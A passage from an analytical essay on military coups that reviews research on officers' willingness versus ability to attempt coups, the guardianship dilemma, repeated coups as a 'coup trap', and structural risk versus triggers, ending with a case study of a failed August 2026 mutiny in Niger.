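Powell's dissertation used the same ratio and found that attempts fell by 31% as it rose from the 20th to the 80th percentile. Choulis and colleagues' estimate amounts to a fall of 49%, but it starts from an army with no vehicles at all, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Powell treated the vehicles as a sign that the army was content, and so less disposed to attempt a coup, whereas Choulis and colleagues argue mainly that vehicles make a coup more dangerous to carry out.

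Both studies suggest that replacing some soldiers with equipment has not made coup attempts more common. This result may depend on tanks needing crews and commanders. A plotter with many tanks still has to persuade other people to take part, which might not be true if AI systems replaced the soldiers themselves. The ratio of vehicles to soldiers also rises when a government cuts its infantry without buying vehicles, but the estimate changed little when Choulis and colleagues accounted for the army's size.

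## Whether disposition and ability can be separated in the evidence

Researchers never observe disposition or ability directly, so they cannot tell from data alone whether armies with more armoured vehicles attempt fewer coups because their soldiers are content or because their soldiers fear a destructive fight.

Those who try to separate disposition from ability argue roughly that they are different causes of a coup and that some conditions affect only one of them. A pay rise, for example, changes what soldiers want, while a rival guard changes what they can do. On this view, an attempt shows that someone was willing and its outcome shows whether he was able, so whatever predicts attempts reflects disposition and whatever predicts success reflects ability. Powell's dissertation reaches a similar conclusion.

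The argument rightly starts by distinguishing disposition from ability, since an officer's anger is different from the number of units that will follow him. But the two can still be correlated, and the argument's other steps are much weaker.

### How ability affects attempts

An officer who weighs his chances will not attempt a coup if they are poor, so a fall in ability can reduce attempts without making anyone more content. Suppose 100 officers have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each tries only if his chance is above 0.8. The table shows what happens if lighter punishment lowers that threshold to 0.6, or if the ruler's countermeasures cut every officer's chance by a tenth.

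| Situation | Officers who try | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 90% |
| Lighter punishment | 40 | 80% |
| Countermeasures | 11 | 85% |

The number of attempts is a poor measure of disposition. Attempts fell by almost half with the countermeasures, so a researcher using this measure would wrongly conclude that the countermeasures had made officers more loyal. The success rate is also a poor measure of ability, because it fell most when punishment became lighter, which changed nobody's ability.

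One way to separate disposition from ability is to find a variable that affects whether officers attempt a coup but not whether they succeed, which a selection model requires anyway. A private grievance nearly fits, because a threat to one officer's career gives him a reason to act without giving the rest of the army a reason to join him. McMahon and Slantchev recount that Uganda's president, Milton Obote, demoted General Idi Amin because he feared him. Amin overthrew Obote in 1971. But a demotion can also take away an officer's troops and contacts, which reduces his ability to carry out a coup. The approach works in principle, but researchers have not yet found a convincing variable for a large set of countries.

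Data on who plotted are more helpful. Of the 477 attempts in Albrecht and colleagues' data, combat officers led 286 and elite officers led 191. An army may have thousands of officers, but only a few are ministers, service chiefs or junta members, so an elite officer is far more likely to lead an attempt than a combat officer, despite having more to lose. This suggests that ability strongly affects attempts, although ambitious people may also be more likely to seek high office.

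These data cover only officers who acted, so they cannot show how many angry captains did nothing. Albrecht and colleagues also dropped a small number of reported coups, especially those whose plotters they could not identify. If those plotters were mostly obscure officers who failed quickly, combat officers look slightly more successful in the data than they were.

### Measures that carry both

McMahon and Slantchev point out that military spending on salaries and pensions improves the status quo for soldiers, while spending on training and equipment can make a coup easier. Some equipment, such as submarines, is of little use in a coup, and payments to civilian contractors affect neither disposition nor ability. Powell acknowledged that spending per soldier reflects both how content soldiers are and how good they are. Researchers who study wars have used the same figure to measure troop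 quality.

Scholars even disagree about what Powell's published article found. Sudduth cites it as evidence that better-funded armies are more likely to succeed, but McMahon and Slantchev report that it found no such increase. Their account is more specific, citing one of Powell's numbered hypotheses, and is closer to the dissertation's result. They argue that researchers can learn little about ability from either result unless they know what the money bought. Albrecht and Eibl collected useful data on officers' salaries, but only for the Middle East and North Africa.

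Purges are harder still to classify, because they remove disloyal officers and free up money for those who remain, but also anger the victims. Estimates of their overall effect differ accordingly. Sudduth reports that Philip Roessler found fewer coup attempts in sub-Saharan Africa after rulers purged rivals and their ethnic groups. Powell did not find such a decrease, nor did Gassebner and colleagues. An estimate near zero could mean that purges have no effect or that large opposing effects cancel out.

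Powell's measures of purges add to the problem. His figures for shrinking armies include the cuts in Europe and the United States after the Cold War. His measure of ethnic groups' lost power is highest in the Congo in the late 1990s, after Mobutu's fall, so the largest "purge" in the data followed a change of regime and was not a ruler's attempt to prevent a coup.

Military influence in government also affects both disposition and ability. Officers who hold high office have more to lose, but they also have better contacts and more authority over other soldiers. In Powell's dissertation, military regimes faced more attempts than civilian ones, with no clear difference in success. The additional attempts probably reflect ability as well as disposition, since elite officers succeed much more often than combat officers. A junta gives more officers the means to stage a coup, but its other members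 also have the means to resist one.

Military academies are another case where disposition and ability are hard to separate. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, found that academies raised the risk of coup attempts between 1950 and 2004, mostly in countries that were not democracies. They argue that academies give officers shared political beliefs and build networks of trust that help them plot. Turkish academies taught the secular principles of the republic's founder, Kemal Atatürk, which officers invoked to justify coups in 1960, 1971 and 1980. After the failed coup of July 2016, the government announced it would close the academies. Closing them would remove both a source of ideological opposition and a place where future officers form close ties, so a later fall in coup attempts would not show which had mattered. Böhmelt and colleagues also cite Quinlivan's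 view that technical training can discourage coups by making officers more aware of the risks.

### Rulers who expect a coup prepare for one

Coup-proofing is most common where rulers feel threatened. Sudduth describes a comparison of Iraq during its war with Iran and North Vietnam during its war with the United States. Saddam Hussein feared a coup, so he purged officers, moved commanders around and created paramilitary forces. North Vietnam's leaders felt safer and relaxed their control over the army. A researcher who compared only coup-proofing and the risk of a coup could easily conclude that coup-proofing causes coups.

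Rulers also respond to coups abroad. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* (Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster) finds, using data from 1976 to 2005, that countries with a history of coups tend to follow one another's level of counterbalancing. It does not find the same pattern among non-democracies in general.

Looking at policies copied from abroad may not solve the problem, even though a copied policy need not reflect a new danger at home. Countries belong to this group only if they have had coups themselves. They may also face similar wars or economic shocks, which could lead them to adopt the same policy and to have coups at the same time.

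The timing of reforms gives better evidence. De Bruin found that coup attempts rose after rulers created new security forces. If rulers' fear of a coup fully explained this rise, attempts should also have risen after they created presidential guards or militarised police. The Strategy Bridge reports that attempts rose only after rulers created militias or intelligence services. But the most frightened rulers may have preferred those types of force, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

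The timing of a coup can also mislead when soldiers expect a reform. Sudduth recounts an argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that soldiers may overthrow a ruler who is preparing to cut their resources. Spending is still high when the coup takes place, so in yearly data it looks like an attempt by a well-funded army, although the soldiers acted because they expected to lose the money.

Case studies can sometimes establish why a ruler acted and what the officers knew, which makes them the best check on timing in a single country. Researchers cannot randomly assign presidential guards to rulers, but they can run laboratory games that vary the prize and the odds separately to test whether people respond to each. These games are less realistic than case studies because the volunteers play for small sums and do not risk execution.

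### The guardianship dilemma

The guardianship dilemma is the problem that an army strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies could also overthrow the ruler. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler appoints a general and decides how strong to make the army. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in power must fight a foreign or domestic enemy.

Let A be the army's strength, which depends on its resources and the general's competence. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability A/(A + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability A/(A + T). The general gets a value of 1 if he takes power and survives, b if he stays loyal and the army wins, and 0 if he is defeated by the guard or the enemy. A coup also costs him c, whatever the result. He attempts one when

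[A/(A + T)] × [A/(A + 1) − b] > c.

The left-hand side is what he gains from a coup. It shrinks as the enemy gets stronger, because he is less likely to survive to enjoy power. The cost stays the same, so a strong enough enemy keeps him loyal.

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25, c at 0.3 and the general's competence at 16 for their graphs, and compare enemies with strengths of 1 and 4. The table shows what their formulas give for these values.

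| Enemy's strength | Best army for fighting it, given the cost | Strongest army that stays loyal | Army the ruler chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength never faces a coup. The ruler keeps the army smaller than would be best for fighting if the enemy is weak, but can safely build the best army for fighting if the enemy is strong.

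Coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. Suppose the ruler expects a strong enemy and builds an army of strength close to 4, but the enemy turns out to be weak. The general then attempts a coup, with about an 80% chance of success. If the enemy had been strong, a coup would have had the same chance of success, but he would have stayed loyal. If the ruler expects a weak enemy, the army stays loyal but may be too small to win.

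The correlation between military strength and coups can therefore run in either direction. Across all countries, stronger armies would seem to bring more coups, because rulers who play safe have weak armies and no coups. Among countries with armies strong enough to rebel, the correlation could be negative. Rulers give the most to the army when they are surest that the enemy is strong, and if they are usually right, those armies have the least reason to rebel. This could explain Powell's finding that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, even if the money didn't make soldiers more content. McMahon and Slantchev do not treat his result as support for their model, because he did not measure disagreement about the threat.

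Rulers also give stronger armies to more loyal generals. In the model, they prefer generals from groups that benefit from the regime, because they can trust these generals with stronger armies. When Syria acquired advanced T-72 tanks, the regime gave them first to units under Alawite commanders, some of them members of the Assad family. A comparison of Syrian units might therefore suggest that tanks make officers loyal, when the regime had given the tanks to officers who were already loyal.

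The evidence for the model is mixed. McMahon and Slantchev expect rulers and generals to disagree most about threats after a long peace and least during a long war, so coups should be rarest in wartime. They cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, though this could also be because soldiers were busy at the front. But Sudduth and Bell found more attempts during civil wars, which the model also covers because it defines enemies broadly. Soldiers in Mali, for example, overthrew President Touré in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, even though they would then have to fight the rebels themselves.

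An army can also betray a ruler without staging a coup. The political scientist Jack Paine argues that soldiers may refuse to defend the regime against an uprising or rebellion. In Paine's account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime. If so, a ruler may keep the army weak for reasons that have little to do with coups, and data on coup attempts will omit much of the disloyalty that the ruler fears.

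### Plots that leave no record

The record of attempts also leaves out plots that officers abandon or the government uncovers. Suppose officers start ten plots and the government stops four, leaving six attempts. If better surveillance lets it stop eight, attempts fall by two-thirds, to two, although officers are as willing as before. The success rate could rise if surveillance mostly catches careless plotters, or fall if it mostly catches large plots with better prospects.

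Mobutu's Zaire shows how much this can matter. Powell cites a 1996 report by Steven Metz, which concluded that Mobutu's rival forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell objects that Metz was counting plots that nobody put into action, and takes these as evidence that Mobutu had deterred any would-be plotters.

Researchers can check whether their results change when they include known conspiracies, such as those in the Cline Center's data. This helps account for plots that governments discovered, but rulers sometimes invent plots, and an abandoned plot may leave no trace. Powell and Thyne had good reason to exclude plots from their list, but the exclusion means that a fall in recorded attempts may reflect better policing.

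### When ability depends on other officers

A plotter needs other officers to join him or stand aside, so his ability consists partly of their disposition. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a pay rise for the whole army affected disposition or ability without specifying whose.

The best way to separate disposition from ability is to study the plotters apart from the officers whose help they need. De Bruin did this in case studies of why some soldiers resisted a coup. The approach works well when there are good records of who joined, who refused and why, but poorly with country-level data, where a single figure for military pay covers the plotters, their potential allies and the units that would fight them.

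### What partial separation allows

Researchers can still get some evidence about whether disposition or ability changed by looking at the number of attempts and the success rate together. If officers judge their chances reasonably well, a change in disposition should usually move the two in opposite directions, as lighter punishment did in the example with 100 officers. A change in ability should usually move them in the same direction, as the countermeasures did.

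| Attempts | Success rate | Simplest explanation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Lower | Disposition rose | Civil war, in Sudduth's study with Bell |
| More | Higher | Ability rose | Popular protest |
| Fewer | Higher | Disposition fell | Military spending, if Sudduth describes Powell's article correctly |
| Fewer | Lower | Ability fell | Military spending, in Powell's dissertation |

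The two entries for military spending show how fragile these explanations are. The explanations also require that only one side changed, that the record of attempts is reasonably complete, and that rulers were not responding to the same danger.

Researchers need fewer assumptions to estimate how often successful coups occur, because they do not have to separate disposition from ability. If a reform reduces successful coups, a ruler benefits whether it worked through disposition or ability. Researchers still have to show that the reform caused the reduction.

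A condition can predict coup attempts without making anyone more disposed to attempt one. A measure may also deter some plotters even if the number of attempts stays the same. For example, counterbalancing may deter some officers and anger others into trying, which would leave the number of attempts unchanged and lower the success rate.

The finding that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed is among the more secure ones. Part of the drop in the success rate could come from resentful officers attempting coups with poor odds, which would be an effect of disposition. But the resistance to coups in De Bruin's case studies is direct evidence of an effect on ability.

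## Why one coup is often followed by another

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010 in only 94 countries, an average of almost five each. The attempts also tend to come close together. Togo had five in 1991 alone, and in August 2026 soldiers in Niger attacked the junta that had seized power three years earlier. Researchers call this pattern the coup trap, because each coup seems to make further coups more likely.

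One coup could lead to another by making officers more willing to try again or by improving their chances of success. But some countries may also be prone to coups for lasting reasons, in which case one coup may follow another without being caused by it.

### How much a coup raises the risk of another

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, but coups may also make countries poorer, so one coup could lead to another only because it damaged the economy. Londregan and Poole therefore jointly estimated how income and past coups affect the chance of a coup and how coups affect economic growth. Low income made coups much more likely. A past coup also raised the risk of another, even after accounting for income, but coups had little effect on growth.

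The Globalist describes a classic study, apparently this one, in which each doubling of income per person cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70%, depending on the region. It describes the trap as a cycle in which instability slows growth and poverty brings more coups.

Newer evidence suggests that coups do harm the economy. PoliSciData's *Coups Cut GDP 10–12% Within Five Years* summarises a study in which income per person was still 10 to 12% lower five years after a successful coup. If doubling income cuts the risk of a coup by 40 to 70%, a loss of that size would raise it by only about 8 to 25%. The risk after a coup is several times higher than usual, so poverty can explain only a small part of the trap.

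Powell estimates that a country has a 0.38 probability of a coup attempt in the year after its last one. This falls to 0.17 after five years without an attempt, 0.049 after ten and 0.0001 after thirty.

The early figures are probably too high for a typical country. If the risk fell steadily between the years Powell gives, more than 80% of attempts would be followed by another within five years. But 94 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data were their country's last as of 2010, so at most 79% were followed by another, sometimes decades later.

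In *Coup Traps*, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found a similar pattern in Africa. They used Patrick McGowan's collection of reports on 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that never became attempts. They divided each year into five 73-day periods, which helped them keep events in order when a country had several in one year. Burkina Faso, for example, had three plots, a failed attempt and a successful coup in 1983.

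The average African country had a 10.4% chance of a plot each year, including plots that led to attempts. Doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7%, while doubling income cut it by 14.3%. Powell's estimates of risk fall by a similar amount, 71%, between the fifth and tenth year without an attempt.

Income mattered more at later stages. In poorer countries, plots were more likely to become attempts and attempts were more likely to succeed, which Collier and Hoeffler attribute to weak states. This may be one reason Londregan and Poole, whose main analysis covered only successful coups, found such a strong effect of income.

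### Whether coups make officers more willing to try

Collier and Hoeffler attribute the trap to a lack of legitimacy. In their view, soldiers' belief that a government has a right to rule is usually what protects it. A government can earn this belief by winning elections or a civil war, or by lasting a long time. One that has just taken power in a coup has done none of these things, and when it defends its own coup it also justifies the next one. Officers then have less reason to fear condemnation from the public or their colleagues, which makes a successful coup more valuable to them.

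Coups also leave some officers worse off. If the officer in the earlier example loses his command in a coup, and the value of his status quo falls from 4 to −5, he will attempt a countercoup that has an even chance of success.

Collier and Hoeffler treat the existence of a coup trap as a test of whether legitimacy matters. The test is weak, because a trap could also appear if officers learned from earlier coups how to succeed, or if some countries were always prone to coups. Their finding that more democratic governments did not face fewer plots also fits the theory awkwardly. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that what gives a government legitimacy at home may differ from what gives it legitimacy abroad.

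*Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler 2006) gives officers a more mercenary motive. It models the army as a protection racket that threatens a coup unless the government raises military spending. Officers who make this threat risk a purge, so it is worth making only where the danger of a coup is already high. The government agrees if refusing would leave it worse off. But a bigger budget also means more officers who might lead a coup, so in the model the risk of a coup rises even when the government agrees. If a first coup raises the underlying danger, it could start a cycle of threats and spending increases that keeps the risk high.

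In their data, governments facing a low risk of a coup cut military spending when the risk rose, while governments facing a high risk, as in much of Africa, increased it. Extortion would produce this pattern, but a frightened ruler might also do the same without any threat, to keep soldiers content or to pay for a rival guard.

### Whether coups make the next one easier

A successful coup shows officers that the government can fall. A commander who has seen the army abandon one president has good reason to expect it to abandon the next, so he is more willing to join another coup.

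*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq, 2026) describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in countries with repeated coups, where people widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon. This atmosphere existed in cases where a statistical model had predicted an overthrow that did not happen. Plotters can exploit these expectations even if few officers care who governs.

Plotters also gain contacts and experience. Nasser led Egypt's coups in both 1952 and 1954. A coup may divide the army into units that joined and units that resisted, which could give the next plotters either ready allies or well-armed opponents.

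If coups mainly improved officers' chances, attempts soon after a coup should succeed unusually often. Singh found that attempts succeed more often in countries where earlier coups succeeded. But among the 144 African attempts analyzed in *Coup Traps*, the chance of success was higher when more time had passed since the previous event. Collier and Hoeffler do not discuss this result, and write that income was the only significant difference between failed and successful attempts.

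These findings can both be right. Singh looked at whether earlier coups had succeeded, while Collier and Hoeffler's measure also included failed attempts and plots that governments had uncovered. A ruler who has just survived a plot is likely to be on guard. In Africa, then, new attempts were more frequent but less successful soon after an earlier event. This pattern fits a rise in disposition better than a rise in ability.

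### Whether some countries are simply prone to coups

A trap can seem to exist even if coups have no effect on later coups. Suppose that 15 countries always have a 30% chance of an attempt each year, and 85 countries always have a 1% chance. Most attempts will occur in the 15 dangerous countries, so a country that has just had one is probably dangerous. But if it then goes ten years without another, it is probably one of the safe ones. The table compares the resulting risks with Powell's estimates.

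| Years without an attempt since the last one | Powell's estimate | Example with no trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The example comes close to Powell's figures for five and ten years, although no country's risk in it ever changes. Powell's model accounts for some differences between countries, such as income and regime type, but any lasting difference it leaves out could produce a similar fall in measured risk. A steep fall in risk over time is therefore poor evidence that one coup causes another.

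Collier and Hoeffler say that countries stay prone to coups because they never get through the dangerous period after a plot, not because of fixed national traits. But none of the models in their tables gives each country its own baseline risk, so their results cannot rule out such traits. *The Coup Trap*, a short overview in a student journal, suggests both that poverty or a lack of competitive elections keeps some countries at risk until those conditions change, and that each coup adds to the danger.

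Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each country only with itself over time, but this tends to introduce a bias. Suppose a country has coups in two randomly chosen years out of ten. The average risk is 20% a year, but the year after one coup has only an 11% chance of containing the other, because the other coup is equally likely to fall in any of the nine remaining years. In a short record, a coup can therefore seem to protect a country against another even if it has no effect.

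It would be more informative to compare countries where an attempt narrowly failed with countries where one narrowly succeeded. The two groups should have similar lasting traits, so if further attempts were more common after successes, the change of government would be a likely reason. This comparison would still miss any effect that failed and successful coups share, such as making soldiers see intervention as normal.

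Powell cites a 1991 study by Lunde, which found that both successful and failed coups in Africa could lead to further coups. This is a problem for the argument that coups recur because new rulers lack legitimacy, since a failed coup leaves the old government in place. Lasting national traits or a general loss of respect for civilian rule would explain the result more easily.

### What happens after failed and successful coups

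A government installed by a coup may not last. *Electoral Reversals* covers the five years after successful coups between 1960 and 2001. Before 1990, most of these coups installed leaders who stayed in power, but most later ones led to competitive elections. If elections make a government more legitimate, coups after 1990 should have been less likely to be followed by another. But a planned election also gives officers who expect to lose from it a reason to stage a coup before it is held.

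After a failed coup, the ruler knows who some of his enemies are and has an excuse to remove them. *Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a study that found that failed coups led autocrats to remove cabinet ministers. High-ranking ministers and those in strategic posts were the most likely to be removed. These ministers are the best placed to stage another coup, so removing them should make one less likely to succeed. Some rulers also use the opportunity to concentrate power.

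Rulers may also use a failed coup to divide their armed forces by creating a rival to the regular army, a practice called counterbalancing. This is dangerous because it can provoke the army. Kyzym (2024), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2025), argues that dictators are more likely to increase counterbalancing after a failed coup. A plausible reason is that the officers most likely to object are then in prison, in exile or under suspicion.

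Kyzym tested the argument by measuring how much counterbalancing changed after failed coups and subtracting the change over the same period in autocracies without one. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, which a simple comparison would not. It can still mislead if rulers were already expanding their guards because they sensed a coup coming. Failed coups had a statistically significant but moderate effect on counterbalancing. Kyzym also traces the process in Sierra Leone and Turkey.

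A failed coup may therefore leave later plotters less able to succeed but just as willing to try, or more so. De Bruin found that new forces both provoke attempts and help to defeat them. If so, attempts should be more frequent and less likely to succeed soon after a failed coup, much as Collier and Hoeffler's African data suggest. Part of the trap would then come from how rulers respond to coups, and legitimacy would have little to do with that part.

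### How Latin American countries left the trap

The best evidence that countries can escape repeated coups comes from Latin America. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, an article on 18 countries there over the twentieth century, found that recent coups raised the risk that presidents would be overthrown, but that open political competition ended the cycle. The risk started high and declined with time where competition was restricted, and was stable and lower on average where it was open. The level of development, inequality and economic growth made no difference.

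These results suggest that winning an open election can give a new president some of the acceptance among soldiers that other governments gain through years in office. Competitive elections also give the losers another way to gain power. Officers and politicians who expect their side to win in four years are better off under the status quo than those who expect permanent exclusion, so they need better odds of success to risk a coup.

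In Africa, by contrast, Collier and Hoeffler found that democracy had no effect on plots, and concluded that economic growth was a more promising remedy than political reform. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. They used a general scale of democracy, on which a country can score higher without giving the opposition a real chance of winning, and they counted plots as well as overthrows.

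It is also possible that open competition lasts only where officers have already lost interest in coups. To show which came first, Lehoucq combines case studies with data on more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which removed the president. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and then negotiated electoral settlements. These coalitions were still facing attacks when they began, so at least some officers had not given up on coups.

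Mexico and Nicaragua escaped the cycle of coups without open political competition. Their rulers built long-lasting dictatorships by purging rivals from the security forces and buying off or exiling civilian opponents. The purges mainly made others less able to stage a coup, while the payments made some of them less willing to try. A long period without coups therefore need not mean that a country's soldiers have accepted civilian rule.

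A country that has stopped having coups can have another. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973, decades after the country had settled into electoral politics. Lehoucq's statistical model failed to predict about a fifth of successful coups in the region, and half of those grew out of struggles between elected branches of government, often pitting the left against the right.

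## Long-term risk and immediate triggers

Coups often follow a visible event, such as a lost battle, a dismissal or a wave of strikes, but many countries experience such events without a coup. Researchers therefore distinguish structural coup risk from triggers. Structural risk comes from slow-changing political, economic and military conditions, while triggers are short-lived events that help explain the timing of an attempt.

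### The structural index

In 2003, Belkin and Schofer argued that researchers should measure structural risk separately from the immediate causes of coups and from the steps rulers take to prevent them. Crises happen almost everywhere, but in this account they lead to coups only where structural conditions allow it, so the trigger explains little beyond a coup's timing.

Powell describes the three parts of their index in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014). The first is whether the country had a coup attempt in the previous five years. The second is the strength of civil society, which they measure by the number of international non-governmental organisations. The third is legitimacy, which they measure by the part of the Polity scale that rates how openly people compete for leadership. They left out economic growth and income because they wanted to measure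 the conditions that make a crisis dangerous rather than the crisis itself. That is a good reason to leave out growth, but income changes slowly and could easily count as structural.

Belkin and Schofer tested the index across countries and found that it significantly improved on earlier models of where coups occur. They also warned that coups may be rare in high-risk countries as well as low-risk ones, so a count of past coups is a poor measure of risk.

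| Country | Years with a trigger, per 100 | Chance that a trigger leads to an attempt | Attempts per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable but calm | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Secure but troubled | 60 | 5% | 3 |

The two countries have the same number of attempts, although a crisis is six times as dangerous in the vulnerable one.

Even if a vulnerable country has no coups, researchers can look for signs that its ruler fears one. Powell reports that Belkin and Schofer found governments at high risk were more likely to divide their armed forces. Powell also used the index to study whether such rulers pick fights abroad, which can rally the army behind them and keep it busy. In global data from 1962 to 2000, raising a state's coup risk from the 20th to the 80th percentile made it 72% more likely to start a militarised dispute with another state. But Belkin and Schofer had found in 2005 that states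 at higher risk were less likely to enter international conflicts, so this evidence for the index is mixed.

The index is also less structural than its purpose suggests, because a country's score jumps after a coup attempt and falls again five years later, even if nothing else has changed.

### Whether triggers have effects of their own

In the example above, triggers affect the number of coup attempts as well as their dates. If the vulnerable country became as troubled as the secure one, it would have 18 attempts per 100 years instead of 3. Triggers would affect only the dates if they were so common that every vulnerable country soon experienced one.

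Hiroi and Omori (2013), in *Causes and Triggers of Coups d'état*, examined the timing of coups in 152 countries. They used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and with circumstances, and accounted for repeated coups in the same country. Regimes that were neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic were the most vulnerable. Their features raised the underlying risk of a coup and made triggering events more dangerous. Very autocratic regimes were much less vulnerable.

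Hiroi and Omori (2015) found a similar combination of long-term risk and immediate trigger in a later study of policy change. They argue that a major change of policy can lead some of the elite to attempt a coup to prevent or limit their losses. They expect the danger to be greatest where wealth is unequal and comes from oil, mining or farming, because owners cannot easily move a mine or a plantation out of the government's reach. In their data, the risk of a coup rose considerably during major policy changes in such societies.

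Both studies support part of Belkin and Schofer's argument, since the effect of a trigger depended on the kind of country in which it occurred. They also suggest that triggers themselves matter, because coup risk rose when they occurred. However, some of these coups might have happened later anyway. To rule that out, researchers would have to show that countries with more triggers have more coups over several decades, not just earlier ones.

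A student project at LSE covering 150 countries over four decades also found that rapid shifts in political and economic conditions predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. In Gassebner and colleagues' test of 66 explanations, growth and strikes had stronger support than income and democracy, although controlling for coup history removed some of the structural risk.

Structural conditions are more useful for comparing regions than for comparing neighbouring states. Inkstick Media's *When Putsch Comes to Shove* summarises Naunihal Singh's argument that structural conditions, including recent successful coups and low economic development, explain the cluster of coups in 2021 and early 2022 better than contagion does. *Rethinking Coup Risk*, however, argues that states in sub-Saharan Africa share many of these vulnerabilities and have similar armies, so structural approaches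 did little to identify which governments would fall. Both can be right, because a condition that Mali shares with its neighbours may explain why the region has many coups without explaining why one happened in Mali.

### One trigger in several countries

If triggers affect only the date of a coup attempt, they are interchangeable, and a vulnerable government that survives one crisis is likely to fall in another. Powell's comparison of leaders who removed or loosened presidential term limits partly tests this.

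| Leader's country | What happened to term limits | Overthrown? |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | President Zelaya tried to abolish them | Yes, in 2009 |
| Niger | President Tandja abolished them | Yes, in 2010 |
| Ecuador | The legislature loosened a one-term limit | No |
| Nicaragua | Abolished within six months of Zelaya's fall | No |
| Chad | Abolished before Tandja's fall | No |
| Algeria | Abolished before Tandja's fall | No |

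Powell attributes the different outcomes to differences in plotters' ability. That may be true, but the comparison does not measure their ability, and the six countries differ in many other ways.

The structural index does not obviously distinguish between these cases either. Honduras had held competitive elections for more than two decades and had no recent coup attempt, so it would have looked fairly safe on two of the index's three parts.

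The comparison is also a weak test of whether triggers are interchangeable, because it covers only one kind of trigger across several countries. A more direct test would follow a single country through several kinds. The events also differed. Zelaya was still trying to change the rules when soldiers removed him, while Tandja had forced his change through in a disputed referendum in August 2009 and stayed in office for another six months. His case suggests that even a well-known trigger may not help much in predicting when a coup will happen.

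### Combining the two distinctions

Both long-term structural conditions and immediate triggers can affect plotters' disposition to attempt a coup or their ability to carry one out. How long a condition lasts does not determine which of these it changes.

| | Affects mainly disposition | Affects mainly ability |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Years of blocked promotions | A presidential guard in the capital |
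| Trigger | A sudden pay cut | The guard's departure for the front |

The expected-value calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose two officers each have a threshold of 0.8, the lowest chance of success they will accept. One puts his chance at 0.75. The other faces a strong presidential guard and puts his at 0.4. A pay cut lowers the value of the status quo from 4 to 1 for both, so their thresholds fall to 0.7. The first officer now attempts a coup, but the second does not.

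Structure determined how far each officer was from acting, which is close to what Belkin and Schofer argue, but whether they acted also depended on the size of the trigger. If the pay cut had lowered the status quo only to 3, the threshold would have been about 0.77 and neither officer would have acted. A trigger can also remove a structural obstacle. If the ruler sends the guard to the front, the second officer's chance might rise from 0.4 to 0.85, and he would then attempt a coup without any pay cut.

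Some measures fall into more than one cell. A guard that has existed for years is a structural obstacle, but creating one may give the regular army a new grievance. *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* argues that leaders hesitate to take such steps when the risk is high, because the steps could prompt a coup, and finds that coup-proofing efforts decline as the risk rises. This seems to contradict Belkin and Schofer's finding that governments at risk divide their forces more. Perhaps these governments divided their forces in safer years but avoid dividing them further when a coup looks likely.

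The index also mixes disposition and ability. Its civil society component reflects plotters' chances of success as well as their motives, because strong civil associations can make a coup fail, as strikers did in Berlin in 1920. Powell notes that Belkin and Schofer did not intend the index to capture opportunity.

### The attempt in Niger in August 2026

General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard before he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023. He justified the coup by blaming Bazoum for corruption and failing to contain jihadist insurgents. Security then got worse, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica. Civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025, and attacks reached the capital, Niamey, in January and June 2026. Tchiani became transitional president, extending military rule to at least 2030. The regime dissolved the political parties,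 and officers with personal ties to him rose to sensitive posts.

Junior soldiers bore much of the burden of the war and had little say in how the junta fought it. In 2025 a junior officer confronted General Moussa Salaou Barmou, a senior member of the junta, over how the war was being fought and the troops' resources. About a week before the attempt, insurgents reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers in the southern region of Dosso, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

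Around midnight on 28 August, gunfire broke out at Niamey's airport, which houses Air Base 101 and the headquarters of Africa Corps, Russia's military force in the country. Rebel soldiers took comrades hostage at the base, and others fought loyal troops near the presidential palace. ABC News reports that the rebels outnumbered the presidential guard and held out at the base for hours. Africa Corps, which probably had only 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, then intervened on the ground and from the air. By late 29 August, loyal forces had regained control and killed or arrested dozens of soldiers.

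| Element | Structure or trigger | Main effect on the rebels | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military rule since 2023 | Structure | Probably raised disposition and ability | How much it changed each |
| Worsening insurgency | Structure | Raised disposition | Whether they wanted power or better conditions |
| Deaths in Dosso | Possible trigger | Raised disposition | Whether they prompted the attempt |
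| Presidential guard | Structure | Lowered ability | Whether it could have won alone |
| Russian troops based in Niamey | Structure | Lowered ability | Whether the rebels expected them to fight |
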